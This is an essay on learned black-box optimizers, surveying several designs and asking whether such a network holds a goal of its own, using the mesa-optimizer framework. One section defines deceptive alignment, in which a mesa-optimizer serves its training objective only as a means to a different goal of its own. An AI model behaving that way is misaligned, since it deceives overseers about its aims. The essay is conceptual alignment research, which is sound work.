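# Does a Learned Black-Box Optimizer Have a Goal of Its Own? Objectives Queried from Outside and Preferences Learned in Training

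## How does a learned black-box optimizer work, and what comes from outside it?

Black-box optimization is the search for the best input to a function that the searcher can evaluate but not inspect. For example, an engineer tuning a neural network can pick a learning rate and a number of layers, train the network for some hours and measure its accuracy, but she has no formula that connects the settings to the result. A chemist who varies temperature and concentration to raise the yield of a reaction faces the same problem. Whatever evaluates the input, such as a simulator, an experiment or a training run, is called the oracle. Each input sent to it is a query, and the number it returns is the score. Queries tend to take a lot of time or money. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) puts the typical limit at a few hundred, so it is important to choose each one well.

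For decades, people wrote the rules for picking queries by hand. A learned black-box optimizer is a neural network that learns such rules by training on many example functions, a stage called meta-training. After that, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay frozen, and a user connects it to an oracle that was not part of the training.

Learned black-box optimizers are an odd case for anyone who asks whether trained systems have goals, because the function to optimize is supplied only after training. On one view, the network has no goal of its own. The goal is in the oracle, and the weights contain only expectations about functions and a way of searching. On the other view, those expectations determine which points are sent to the oracle, and so can act as a preference for some points over others. To assess these views, it helps to know which parts of the system are fixed by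 training, which are written by a programmer, and which come with the task.

### The query loop

Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, describe a black-box optimizer as a loop:

1. Propose a point, given the current state of knowledge.
2. Observe the score of that point.
3. Update the state of knowledge, and start again.

They fill in the loop with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which is a network that runs again and again with the same weights and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each run to the next. In round t it computes

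(hₜ, xₜ) = RNN(hₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ₋₁ is the previous query, yₜ₋₁ is its score, and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state, which serves as the memory of everything before that. The network outputs a new hidden state and the next query xₜ, which goes to the oracle. The network gets only the score from the function, one number per round. Chen and colleagues trained for searches of up to 100 rounds (the number of queries in training is the horizon), so in a search of that length the network receives 100 numbers from outside, some of them perhaps noisy.

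From here on, higher scores are better. Chen and colleagues minimize, so their scores need a minus sign to match this convention.

The first round has no previous query or score, so Chen and colleagues feed in dummy values, x₀ = 0 and y₀ = 0. The weights and the starting value of the hidden state alone therefore determine the first query, and a given network starts every search at the same point, whatever function the oracle evaluates. In the parallel version, where several workers can evaluate points at once, the network receives dummy values until every worker has a point to evaluate. With five workers, the number used to tune an image classifier, the network chooses the first five queries before any score comes back.

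Chen and colleagues trained the network's weights on a large supply of artificial functions. They ran the network on these functions for a fixed number of rounds and adjusted the weights by gradient descent so that the queries scored better. They tried several definitions of "better", which differ in how strongly they encourage exploration. Gradient descent requires computing how the score changes when the query moves slightly, which is easy for an artificial function and impossible for a real black box. They needed that information only in training, because at test time the network uses only the scores.

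The learned optimizer's practical attraction was speed. Excluding the time the oracle takes, it ran 100 rounds in about a tenth of a second, while Spearmint, a well-known hand-engineered package, took between 20 and 46 minutes on the same test functions.

### Bayesian optimization, the hand-designed counterpart

Spearmint belongs to a family of methods called Bayesian optimization, the source of most of the vocabulary for learned optimizers. The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might be producing the scores, set before any score is observed. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores at any finite set of points as jointly normally distributed, with strong correlations between scores at nearby points. A high score at one point therefore raises the expected scores of its neighbours, and this effect fades with distance at a rate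 set in the prior.

Each new score updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, and the updated model is the surrogate. For every point x in the search region, it gives an expected score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the uncertainty in that expectation. If the scores are noiseless, σ is zero at points already queried and grows with distance from them.

The surrogate describes the function but does not choose anything. For that the method needs an acquisition function, a rule that rates every candidate point by how worthwhile it is to query next. The most common one is expected improvement, and Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose one query remains, and afterwards the searcher must hand over the best point evaluated so far. Let b be the best score up to now. Querying x improves on b by f(x) − b if that difference is positive, and by nothing otherwise. Since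 f(x) is still unknown, take the average under the surrogate:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − b, 0)]

The surrogate gives f(x) a normal distribution, so this average has a closed form. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) states it for minimization. With higher scores better it becomes

EI(x) = (μ(x) − b) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − b) / σ(x)

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. Take a best score of 10 and two candidates. The first has an expected score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and its expected improvement is about 0.40. The second has an expected score of only 9 but a standard deviation of 3, and its expected improvement is about 0.76. The optimizer queries the second point, although it expects a lower score there, because the chance of a large gain counts and the size of a loss does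 not. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

Frazier notes that expected improvement is optimal only when one query remains. Computing the best choice when more queries remain is possible in principle but extremely hard in practice, which is one reason to hope that an optimizer trained over a whole sequence of queries might do better than a formula like expected improvement.

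Even in this hand-built method, a person picks the prior and the acquisition function before the search begins, so a good deal comes from outside the oracle. In the standard setup the prior is the same everywhere, so all points look equally good before there are any scores, and the procedure in Frazier's tutorial begins with a batch of spread-out points, often random ones. Frazier also mentions priors with a built-in trend, for users who believe the function has one. With such a prior, expected improvement would be higher on one side of the search region before the first score arrived.

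### Which part does training replace?

Learned optimizers differ mainly in how much of this machinery the network takes over. Several recent ones are called "in-context" because their weights stay fixed and they adapt to a new function only through the queries and scores in their input. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) uses a trained policy (a rule that picks the next query from the history) to avoid repeatedly fitting a surrogate and searching for the acquisition function's maximum. The kinds below overlap. For example, the recurrent network of Chen and colleagues was also trained on functions drawn from a Gaussian process prior.

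A recurrent policy replaces both the surrogate and the acquisition function with one network that updates a hidden state and outputs the next query. In *Meta-Learning for Black-box Optimization*, TV, Malhotra and colleagues (2019) changed the design of Chen and colleagues in two ways that affect what comes from outside the optimizer. They draw the first query at random from the whole domain, so the weights no longer fix it. They also rescale each score before the network receives it, subtracting the average of the scores so far and dividing by roughly their standard deviation, because the range of a real black box is unknown in advance. After one query, the average is the score itself, so the network always receives a zero. The second query therefore depends on the weights and the location of the first query, but not on the first query's score.

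A learned acquisition function is a more modest replacement. It keeps the Gaussian process and the loop but uses a network in place of the formula for expected improvement. *Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization* (Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2019) introduced MetaBO, in which the network rates a point from the Gaussian process's mean and uncertainty there, the point's location, the current step number and the total budget. Expected improvement does not depend on the location once the mean and uncertainty are known, but a network that takes the location as input can rate one region above another even when the Gaussian process gives both the same mean and uncertainty.

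A third approach trains a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, on records of past searches. In *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization*, Song, Gao and colleagues collected histories from several existing algorithms on many tasks and trained a network, RIBBO, to predict the next query from the history before it. Plain imitation would copy the bad algorithms along with the good ones, so they labelled each step of a history with the total regret still to come, where a query's regret is the gap between the best possible score and the score it got. At test time the user asks for good behaviour by setting that number to zero for the latest step, and the procedure corrects the earlier entries as scores arrive. The correction requires the best possible score, which has to come from outside along with the scores of the queries. The first query again follows from placeholder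 inputs, but here it is drawn at random from a distribution that the network outputs.

The optimization histories used for training can be entirely synthetic. To train the model in *ZeroShotOpt* (2025), Meindl and colleagues generated 1.6 million artificial functions with 2 to 20 inputs and ran 12 variants of Bayesian optimization on each, with 50 evaluations per run. A model trained this way learns search behavior from the hand-designed methods that produced its training data.

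One can also skip the histories and train a policy directly on functions drawn from a prior. *IQS-BO* (Geminiani and Klein, 2026) does this using only scores. Each training example consists of an artificial function, some evaluated points, and a set of candidate points. Because the function is artificial, the program can evaluate it at every candidate to find the best one. The network learns to identify that candidate from the evaluated points alone. Geminiani and Klein prove that this training objective pushes the network's output towards the probability that each candidate is the best of the set, given the scores so far and the training prior. The architecture can only approximate this probability, since it rates each candidate separately from the others. At test time, the optimizer queries the candidate with the highest predicted probability.

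The weights of IQS-BO should therefore contain a precisely defined set of expectations about functions. These expectations measurably affect its performance. Geminiani and Klein trained the same architecture once on a narrow prior and once on a broad mixture that included plateaus and narrow peaks, then ran both versions on the same ten three-dimensional problems, with the same oracles and loop. The version with the broad prior finished closer to the optimum than a standard Gaussian-process method in 77 to 80 percent of paired runs, compared with 65 to 70 percent for the version with the narrow prior.

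IQS-BO also has a hand-written sampler, which comes from neither training nor the oracle. The sampler draws the candidates in each round, partly by making small changes to the best points so far, and the network can query only those candidates. When Geminiani and Klein replaced those small changes with evenly spread candidates, the original version won 84 to 88 percent of the paired runs. Much of the network's apparent skill at refining a good solution depends on the sampler including small changes to that solution among the candidates.

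POP, short for Prior-fitted Optimizer Policies, shares the idea of training on a synthetic prior but is not a black-box optimizer in the strict sense. Kobiolka, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, give the network the gradient at test time, that is, the direction in which the function changes fastest at the current point. They minimize, and each step has the form

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇f(xₜ₋₁)

where ∇f is the gradient and ηₜ holds one step size per coordinate. The network outputs only ηₜ, which is always positive. The function therefore decides whether each coordinate goes up or down, and the weights decide how far. That still leaves the weights plenty of influence, since a large enough step jumps out of one valley and into another. POP starts from ten random points and takes the best of them as its starting position, so here too the weights have no say in the opening.

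Kobiolka and colleagues trained POP on about 1.6 million two-dimensional functions, which were mixtures of simple bowls and wavy Gaussian-process surfaces, and rewarded it for each new best value it found. On 47 standard test functions with one to six inputs, POP had the best average rank of nine methods, although TPE, an older Bayesian method, did better on average regret after 100 steps. In a side experiment, they had the network output the next point directly instead of a step size. This version did slightly worse, with an average improvement of 0.199 against 0.213 on their normalized scale.

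Finally, the optimizer can be a language model that reads the history as text. Song and colleagues describe an early system of this type, OptFormer (2022), as a text-based model trained to imitate a range of existing algorithms. They say its drawback is that the user has to specify which algorithm to imitate. A general-purpose language model can also be used as the optimizer, without special training. Someone writes the past queries and scores into the prompt, perhaps with a description of the task, and asks for the next point. The wording of the prompt then gives the model outside information besides the scores. If the prompt calls a variable "learning rate", the model can use what it learned about learning rates from its training text, so it may make a sensible first guess without using the scores.

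The table shows the division for each kind, with classical Bayesian optimization for comparison. The third column lists the parts a programmer writes, which are easy to forget when the choice seems to be between the weights and the oracle.

| Kind of optimizer | Fixed in the weights | Written by hand | Arrives at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Bayesian optimization | Nothing (no trained network) | Form of the prior, acquisition function, starting design | Scores, search region |
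| Recurrent policy (Chen and colleagues' design) | First query, memory update, rule for the next query | Dummy inputs | One score per query |
| Learned acquisition function (MetaBO) | Rating of each candidate point, including any effect of its location | Gaussian process surrogate, the loop around it | Scores (by way of the surrogate), search budget |
| Sequence model trained on histories (RIBBO) | Distribution over the next query, given the history | Placeholder inputs, regret target of zero | Scores, best possible score |
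| Policy trained on a prior, scores only (IQS-BO) | Estimated probability that each candidate is the best | Candidate sampler | Starting data, scores |
| Policy trained on a prior, with gradients (POP) | Step size for each coordinate | Gradient-step rule, scaling of inputs | Ten random starting points, scores, gradients |
| Language model with a written history | Associations from training text, rule for continuing the history | Format of the prompt | Task description, past queries and scores |

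## Why might such an optimizer have no goal of its own?

This debate relies on definitions from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A planning program meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. Good results alone therefore do not show that a system is an optimizer, since the definition depends on the algorithm inside it.

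Training may sometimes produce a network that does run such a search. Hubinger and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the training algorithm. Programmers choose the base objective, which is the criterion training uses to select the network. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses to select its own outputs, and it is whatever happened to work well in training.

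The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, since both earn full reward in training. If it learned to look for red things, then in a maze with blue doors and some red objects it will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. That agent has a goal of its own, because training built the goal in and the new maze does not change it.

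A learned black-box optimizer does not seem to need anything like "look for red things" in its weights. The deflationary argument turns this impression into a claim about goals:

1. A system has a goal of its own only if it selects among options by an objective that is already fixed inside it when the task arrives.
2. The function that a learned black-box optimizer optimizes arrives only at test time, through the oracle.
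3. Training leaves expectations about functions and a way of searching in the weights, and neither of these is an objective.
4. If someone connects the same weights to a different oracle, the optimizer searches for high scores on the new function instead.
5. So a learned black-box optimizer has no goal of its own.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 to 3, and step 4 is evidence for step 3. Step 2 is the least controversial because it only describes the setup. People disagree about what counts as a goal, what the weights contain, and what it means that the target is so easy to change.

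### Does the definition cover networks trained to optimize?

Hubinger and colleagues' remarks on similar systems give reasons both for and against thinking that such an optimizer has a goal of its own. They set aside "meta-optimization," where the task itself is optimization, as when a learned system helps tune gradient descent. They grant that such a system is a kind of learned optimizer, but they want to study search that nobody asked for, which training produces because it helps with some other task.

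"Risks from Learned Optimization" names meta-learned reinforcement learners as the closest thing to mesa-optimizers in the research of its time. These networks learn by trial and error in new environments. In one of the paper's examples, by Wang and colleagues, the network coped with very different environments without retraining for each one. Networks trained to pick queries seem to fall outside the paper's subject because optimization is their task. But one of them, the recurrent optimizer of Chen and colleagues, also adapts to each new function without retraining.

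Hubinger and colleagues cite Andrychowicz and colleagues both as their example of meta-optimization and as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, so that a planner's internal search could itself be learned. The exclusion therefore seems to be a choice of topic. It does not show whether a network trained to optimize has an objective. Such a network might work by internal search, memorized rules of thumb, or a mix of the two.

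If anything, their reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers apply strongly here. They offer a toy model in which training has a total of P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. There are N tasks, and each needs its own solution. Training can spend c(s) bits on making a network that does s bits of search per task at run time. It spreads what is left over the N tasks as ready-made solutions. Each task then benefits from

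(P − c(s)) / N + s

If c(s) rises smoothly, this is highest where c′(s) = N, provided the budget P is large enough to reach that point. It is therefore worth building in more run-time search until one further bit of it requires N bits of training. With a single task, run-time search is worthwhile only if it requires less training than a ready-made solution. With 1.6 million training functions, as in *ZeroShotOpt*, it can require up to 1.6 million times as much and still be worthwhile.

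Hubinger and colleagues warn that their model makes many questionable simplifications. One that matters a lot here is the assumption that each function needs a completely separate solution, since functions drawn from the same prior have much in common. Still, I would be surprised if such varied training produced no adaptation at run time. But the model does not show which objective that adaptation would serve.

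### An optimizer with an empty slot

One way to defend the first step of the argument is to write an optimizer as a function with two arguments, O(X, f), where X is a set of candidates, f is the objective, and the output is the best candidate O can find. Suppose X is a set of battery designs. O looks for designs that store a lot of energy if f measures capacity, and for light ones if f measures lightness. Without f, O has no basis for choosing among the designs.

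Fixing f permanently produces a different object, O_f(X), which needs only the candidates as input. It picks by the same criterion whatever candidates it receives, so it has a goal in the usual sense. The red-seeking maze agent is an example, because the maze supplies the possible routes and the agent already contains the criterion for choosing among them. A mesa-objective must also be built in, since Hubinger and colleagues hold that a mesa-optimizer's internal workings entirely determine its objective.

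This distinction came up in a forum discussion about whether the language model GPT-4 is a mesa-optimizer. One side argued that gradient descent is an optimizer in the 2019 sense only when it is applied to a particular loss, not as a general method. In a real training run, someone chooses the loss and it stays fixed, so people can talk about "the" base objective. It is an extra assumption that trained networks also have fixed objectives, and GPT-4 seems to be a counterexample because it can work towards many targets depending on the prompt.

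The other side saw gradient descent as a reason to reject this reading. Hubinger and colleagues clearly count learning algorithms as optimizers, and gradient descent is the standard learning algorithm. It optimizes whatever function it is given, and without one it optimizes nothing. GPT-4 usually optimizes nothing either unless prompted to. People also spend time not optimizing anything, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot be optimizers.

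I think both sides can be mostly right, because they disagree about the word "optimizer" and the deflationary argument is about goals.

Someone can accept that O is an optimizer even before it is given an objective, yet deny that it has a mesa-objective. The terms that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 include no name for an optimizer without a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues allow that a trained network may lack a mesa-objective, but the reason they give is that it may not be optimizing at all.

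The notation O(X, f) omits the trained optimizer's weights θ, however. With them included, the optimizer is O_θ(X, f), and two networks with different weights can return different points for the same candidates and the same function. They would agree on the best point given unlimited queries and perfect search, but they may not with a hundred queries. The open slot for f therefore supports the deflationary argument only to the extent that the weights affect how well the search works, and not which points it favours.

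### Is a changeable target a sign of optimization or of having no goal?

Step 4 relies on the optimizer being retargetable, meaning that someone can give it a different objective to pursue without changing the rest of the system. Some people think this property is what makes a system an optimizer. That view comes from a dispute about transformers, the networks behind language models.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, studied small transformers on regression tasks. The network receives pairs of numbers (aᵢ, bᵢ) and has to predict b for a new a. They found weights with which one simplified layer does the same computation as one step of gradient descent on the squared error. For a model that predicts b as w times a, that step is

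w ← w − η Σᵢ (w aᵢ − bᵢ) aᵢ

where η is the step size. Trained networks with several such layers behaved much like several steps of gradient descent. (Larger language models are another matter, and one later forum post has the title *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*.)

The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes two opposite reactions to this work. One commenter, davidad, took the result as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice. Another, nostalgebraist, replied that the networks contain a formula that happens to be the right step for squared error, not a method for descending whatever function they are given, and that no input can make them reduce a different kind of error.

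For example, suppose every aᵢ is 1 and the bᵢ are 0, 0 and 9, so the task is to find one number w close to all three. The squared error is lowest at the mean, 3, and the absolute error at the median, 0. Starting from w = 1, a squared-error step increases w and an absolute-error step decreases it. A network with the squared-error step in its weights increases w even if the user wanted the median.

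According to nostalgebraist, calling such a network an optimizer is empty, because the same is true of any program if the objective is defined as doing whatever the program does. Hubinger and colleagues note the same problem, since a bottle cap would then count as optimizing for behaving like a bottle cap. They avoid it by requiring an internal search and an explicit objective, while nostalgebraist requires that the objective can change.

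A learned black-box optimizer passes nostalgebraist's test, since a new oracle is enough to redirect it. But combining the test with the deflationary argument leads to an odd result. If only retargetable systems are optimizers, and no retargetable system has a goal of its own, then no optimizer can have a goal of its own. That would rule out misaligned mesa-optimizers by definition.

The problem goes away if we ask how the target can change. Suppose a programmer could find where the maze agent represents "red" and change it to "door" without altering the route planner. The agent would be retargetable by editing its network, but it would still have a goal of its own in ordinary use, because no maze it encounters will change what it looks for. A user redirects a black-box optimizer through its normal input, and only this easier kind of change supports step 4. The forum post calls the retargetable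 definition sensible but raises both cases: a prompt that switches between kinds of error, and a parameter inside the network that someone has to alter. It suggests there may be no clear cutoff between redirecting a circuit and replacing it.

It also matters which part of the system one calls the objective. The regression networks accept any data, and new data give a new best w, so in a sense they are retargetable too, but they always use squared error. A black-box optimizer accepts any function but always looks for the highest point, so a user who wants the lowest has to flip the sign of the scores. Both systems therefore have a fixed part, but only squared error helps to determine the right answer (3 and not 0 in the example). When the fixed part is "higher is better", the right answer depends entirely on the oracle. The deflationary argument therefore holds up well for the best point,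 though it is less clear-cut for how the optimizer gets there.

### Do the weights contain only expectations?

Hubinger and colleagues give step 3 some support in a footnote. They point out that training can put information about the base objective into a network without making it part of the mesa-objective. The information could instead be part of a prior on tasks. For example, a network that tunes other networks might have a learned prior that small learning rates tend to do well. By itself, this is a belief about the scores, and new scores can correct it.

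However, the paper also gives a reason to doubt that this distinction will stay so clear. Training can reduce the computation a network needs by finding in advance which features go with success and building in the pursuit of those features. The paper compares this with evolution, which left people wanting food and company directly, without calculating how a meal will affect the spread of their genes. Such shortcuts help when the link between the feature and success is stable. In black-box optimization each query uses a lot of resources, so a good shortcut would probably be very useful.

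The base objective shows how a ranking of points can get into the weights. Suppose training rewards the total score over T queries, averaged over the training functions:

J(θ) = E[f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_T)]

Unless the first query is random, x₁ is the same for every function, so its expected score is the average height of the training functions at that point, m(x₁) = E[f(x₁)]. If m is the same everywhere, no point has an advantage. If the training functions tended to peak on the left, a start on the left earns more. (The first score also carries information that helps later queries, so the best first query is not always the highest point of m.)

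So the weights can bias the optimizer toward some points before the oracle has returned any scores. A defender of the deflationary argument can answer that this is only a forecast, which the optimizer revises when the scores turn out differently. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on the optimizer collecting scores that could prove the forecast wrong.

### A goal that points outside the network

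Even if the weights contain no ranking of points, they might contain a more abstract goal, such as "raise whatever the oracle returns". Hubinger and colleagues describe something similar when they discuss how a mesa-optimizer could come to do well on the base objective after long and varied training. They list three ways:

- Its mesa-objective turns into a copy of the base objective. They call this internal alignment.
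- It keeps a different mesa-objective but learns what the base objective is, and serves it only as a means to its own ends. They call this deceptive alignment.
- Its mesa-objective comes to "point to" what it has learned about the base objective. They call this corrigible alignment.

One taxi driver might memorize a single address, while another follows the rule of going wherever the passenger says. The second driver can use the same rule for every destination. A rule that points to an objective in this way can also take less space to store than a full copy of the objective, because the environment supplies the details each time.

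"Raise whatever the oracle returns" has the same structure. The rule stays in the weights, and the oracle determines which quantity to raise. In hand-designed Bayesian optimization, the pointer is explicit in the formula for expected improvement, where f stands for whatever function the oracle evaluates.

In Hubinger and colleagues' account, however, the pointer leads to the base objective. For a learned black-box optimizer, that objective is average performance on the training functions, which differs from the function behind a new oracle. Training still favours a pointer to the current function, because a network does well on average by optimizing whichever function it is given. But this is an extension of their idea, not an instance of it.

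The network may also not represent such a rule at all. A recurrent policy might continue in the same direction after a good score and turn back after a bad one, which would raise the scores without any internal search for high-scoring options. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* classifies strategies like this as mesa-control, with the thermostat as the example, and distinguishes them from mesa-search. The two can look the same from outside. MetaBO has something closer to an explicit objective, because a hand-written search looks for the point that its network rates highest.

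If a pointer counts as a goal, the conclusion in step 5 is too strong. The rule "raise whatever the oracle returns" is fixed inside the network before it receives the task, so it meets step 1's condition for a goal. The deflationary argument then supports only the narrower claim that the optimizer has no goal of its own about which points are good.

That narrower claim would still matter in practice. Suppose a simulator wrongly gives high scores to bridges that would collapse. An optimizer that follows the scores will find such bridges, but the fault lies with the simulator. Hubinger and colleagues would treat this as an outer alignment problem, a gap between the objective people specified and the one they wanted, rather than an inner alignment problem, a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Most functions are harmless to optimize, so the danger would depend mainly on what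 the oracle measures and what people do with the result.

### When does the argument hold?

The narrower claim is only true if the optimizer's choices really do follow the scores. This gives two conditions that one can check.

**Every choice depends on real scores.** No optimizer can meet this condition strictly, because it has to choose its first query before it has any scores. A more sensible condition is that choices made without scores should not determine where the search ends up. An optimizer that starts at a random point usually meets this condition. One with a fixed start, like Chen and colleagues' network, can also meet it if it leaves the area when the scores there are poor and has enough queries left to look elsewhere.

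**Reversing the function reverses the search.** Replacing f with −f makes the best point the worst, so an optimizer that follows the scores should end up near f's lowest point. For example, if f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, a good optimizer finishes near 1 on f and near 0 on −f. Suppose another optimizer finishes at 0.9 on f and at 0.6 on −f. The scores have an effect, since reversing them moves the end point by 0.3. But the midpoint of the two results is 0.75 rather than 0.5, so there is also a pull to the right that stays the same when the scores change sign.

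Such a pull does not by itself prove that the optimizer has a goal, because the reversed function may be unlike anything in training. Suppose the task is to find the lowest point, and every training function was a bowl with its bottom near the middle. An upside-down bowl has its lowest points at the edges, which the network never needed to search during training. The test is fairer for an optimizer trained on draws from a Gaussian process with mean zero, because this prior makes f and −f equally likely, so training does not favor performance on either one.

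An optimizer can also meet both conditions on some functions and fail them on others. A few scores are enough to show which way to go on a steep function, but they give little information on a nearly flat or very noisy one, so the expectations in the optimizer's weights have more influence over where it searches.

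## What does training fix about how the scores are used?

An oracle returns one number per query, but the choice of what to query next also depends on whether high or low scores are good, whether every score counts or only the best one, how much risk is acceptable, and when the search must end. The rule "raise whatever the oracle returns" is incomplete without these choices. In hand-designed Bayesian optimization, a person makes them by picking the acquisition function and the budget. In a learned optimizer, most of them end up in the weights because they follow from the criterion that meta-training rewards.

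Whether the optimizer minimizes or maximizes the scores is the easiest thing to change. Chen and colleagues trained their network to minimize and TV and colleagues trained a similar one to maximize, but a user can reverse either by flipping the sign of the scores. No equally simple change to the scores turns an optimizer that optimizes the scores of all its queries into one that optimizes only the best score.

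### Four training criteria

Chen and colleagues discuss four criteria for training the network. Each is an average over the training functions f for a search of T queries. With higher scores better, they are:

- Final value: E[f(x_T)]
- Summed value: E[Σₜ f(xₜ)]
- Expected improvement: E[Σₜ EI(xₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]
- Observed improvement: E[Σₜ max(f(xₜ) − bₜ₋₁, 0)]

Here bₜ₋₁ is the best score before query t, and EI is the acquisition function from Bayesian optimization, computed from the scores up to that point.

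Under the first criterion, only the last query counts, so the network can use all the others to gather information. Chen and colleagues prefer the sum because the final value gives training little information, just one number at the end of a long search. They report results for the three criteria other than the first.

Maximizing the sum is the same as minimizing cumulative regret, the total regret over all queries. Most users care about the best score found, and Chen and colleagues treat the sum as a proxy for it. They point out that the sum doesn't explicitly encourage exploration, which can make training difficult.

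The two improvement criteria, expected improvement and observed improvement, encourage exploration. Because the training functions come from a Gaussian process, a program can compute the expected improvement of every query the network makes, and training on it favours queries that a Bayesian optimizer would also rate highly. Training on observed improvement is much easier because it skips this computation and uses the gain that actually occurred.

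The observed improvements have a simple total. If a search returns 3, 7, 5 and 9, the gains after the first query are 4, 0 and 2, which add up to 6, or 9 − 3. From the second query on, the total is always the best score minus the first score, so a bad score along the way costs nothing. (A network could also earn more by starting at a poor point. When the training functions have the same average height everywhere, no starting point is poor on average and this loophole closes.)

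Expected improvement is the average observed improvement, given the scores so far. The two criteria therefore agree on average if the scores are noiseless and the formula uses the same Gaussian process that generated the training functions. The important difference is between these two and the sum.

### The same scores, two different queries

Suppose two optimizers have each queried point A and got 10, their best score so far. Each has one query left and can either query A again, which would return 10, or try a new point B. Both assign probability 1/4 to B returning 14 and 3/4 to B returning 4.

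The first optimizer counts every query. Repeating A adds 10 to its total, and querying B adds 14/4 + 3 × 4/4 = 6.5 on average, so it repeats A. The second counts only the best score. Repeating A gains nothing, while querying B has a 1/4 chance of raising the best score by 4, for an average gain of 1, so it queries B. The optimizers have the same scores and the same expectations about B, and neither has made a mistake.

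The deadline matters too. If n queries remain, the first optimizer can repeat A every time for a total of 10n. Or it can try B once and then repeat whichever point is better, which earns on average

6.5 + (n − 1)(14/4 + 3 × 10/4) = 6.5 + 11(n − 1)

This is more than 10n when n is at least 5, so the optimizer tries B with five queries left but stays at A with four.

If the bad outcome at B is −100 instead of 4, the optimizer that counts every query should try B only if at least 83 queries remain. For the optimizer that counts only the best score, B still has an average gain of 1.

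The right attitude depends on what a query does in the world. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a medical trial with a cosmetics test. The two could produce the same scores. In a trial for a severe disease, each query treats a patient, so every bad result matters, whereas a company testing formulas for a cream mainly needs the one it finally sells to be good.

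Bubeck and colleagues also prove that the two aims conflict in the long run. They study multi-armed bandits, which are sets of options that each pay out at random with an unknown average. After n tries, the searcher recommends one option. The simple regret rₙ is the gap between the best option's average and that of the recommended option, while the cumulative regret Rₙ adds up the gaps for all the options tried along the way. Suppose a strategy keeps E[Rₙ] below a constant times ε(n) on every problem where the options pay 0 or 1. Then for any three or more such options with different chances of paying, none of them certain to pay, the options can come in an order for which

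E[rₙ] ≥ (Δ/2) e^(−D ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up, and D is a constant that depends on the options. The slower ε grows, the higher this floor on the simple regret. The best strategies for cumulative regret have ε(n) = ln n, so their simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of n. Trying all options equally often makes it shrink exponentially. A low total requires nearly abandoning any option that looks bad, and a searcher who does that will be slow to discover that an option only looked bad by chance.

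The theorem concerns large n. For small or moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues find that strategies built for low cumulative regret can give better final recommendations than equal sampling. Learned optimizers often have 100 queries or fewer, so the theorem alone does not show that training on the sum will make them worse at finding the best point.

### What the criteria did to the search

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence. They drew the training functions from a Gaussian process with a fixed length scale, the distance over which scores stay strongly correlated. They began training with searches of 10 queries and gradually lengthened them to 100. They trained networks this way on the different criteria and compared them by the best score found by each step. The networks trained on expected or observed improvement did better than the one trained on the sum, both on new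 functions from the same Gaussian process and on four standard test functions with two to six inputs.

In a one-dimensional example, all the optimizers explored at first and later settled around one peak. The network trained on the sum explored less than the others and often missed the global optimum. The network trained on observed improvement kept exploring even in the later stages, and the one trained on expected improvement behaved most like Spearmint, the hand-engineered package.

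The comparison somewhat favours the improvement criteria because it uses the best score, which the sum only approximates. An optimizer that settles early on a good peak may miss the best one and still have a high total. The contrast between the two improvement-trained networks is harder to explain, since their criteria nearly agree on average. It may come from chance or from how training went, and one example is weak evidence.

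The lack of exploration may have another cause. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes a failure in agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize their cumulative reward over a sequence of attempts. Exploring lowers reward at first and raises it later only if the agent can already use what it finds. Early in training it cannot, so it learns to avoid exploring and keeps choosing a familiar option that is above average but not the best. Longer training does not fix this. The paper proposes training one policy to explore and another to exploit.

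Such an agent does badly even by its own training criterion. If something similar happened to Chen and colleagues' sum-trained network, its early settling was partly left over from training and not the best way to earn a high total. The parallel is only suggestive, because they trained the network by gradient descent through known functions, not by reinforcement learning.

TV and colleagues changed the criterion in another way. They penalized the network at every step for the gap between the best possible score and the best score so far:

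E[Σₜ γ⁻ᵗ (y* − bₜ)]

Here y* is the best possible score, which is needed for training but not for running the finished optimizer, and γ = 0.98 gives later steps more weight. In a search of 60 queries, the last step counts about 3.2 times as much as the second. Like observed improvement, this criterion isn't affected by bad scores after a good one, but it also rewards speed. If two searches start with the same score and both reach a best score of 9, one at query 5 and the other at query 20, they are rated equally under observed improvement, while the first is rated higher under TV and colleagues' criterion.

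The results mostly fit this. On functions with two inputs, the network trained on regret was ahead of the other network in the early steps and about level with it by the end. With six inputs, it was ahead throughout. The two networks also used different values of γ, because each criterion worked best with its own.

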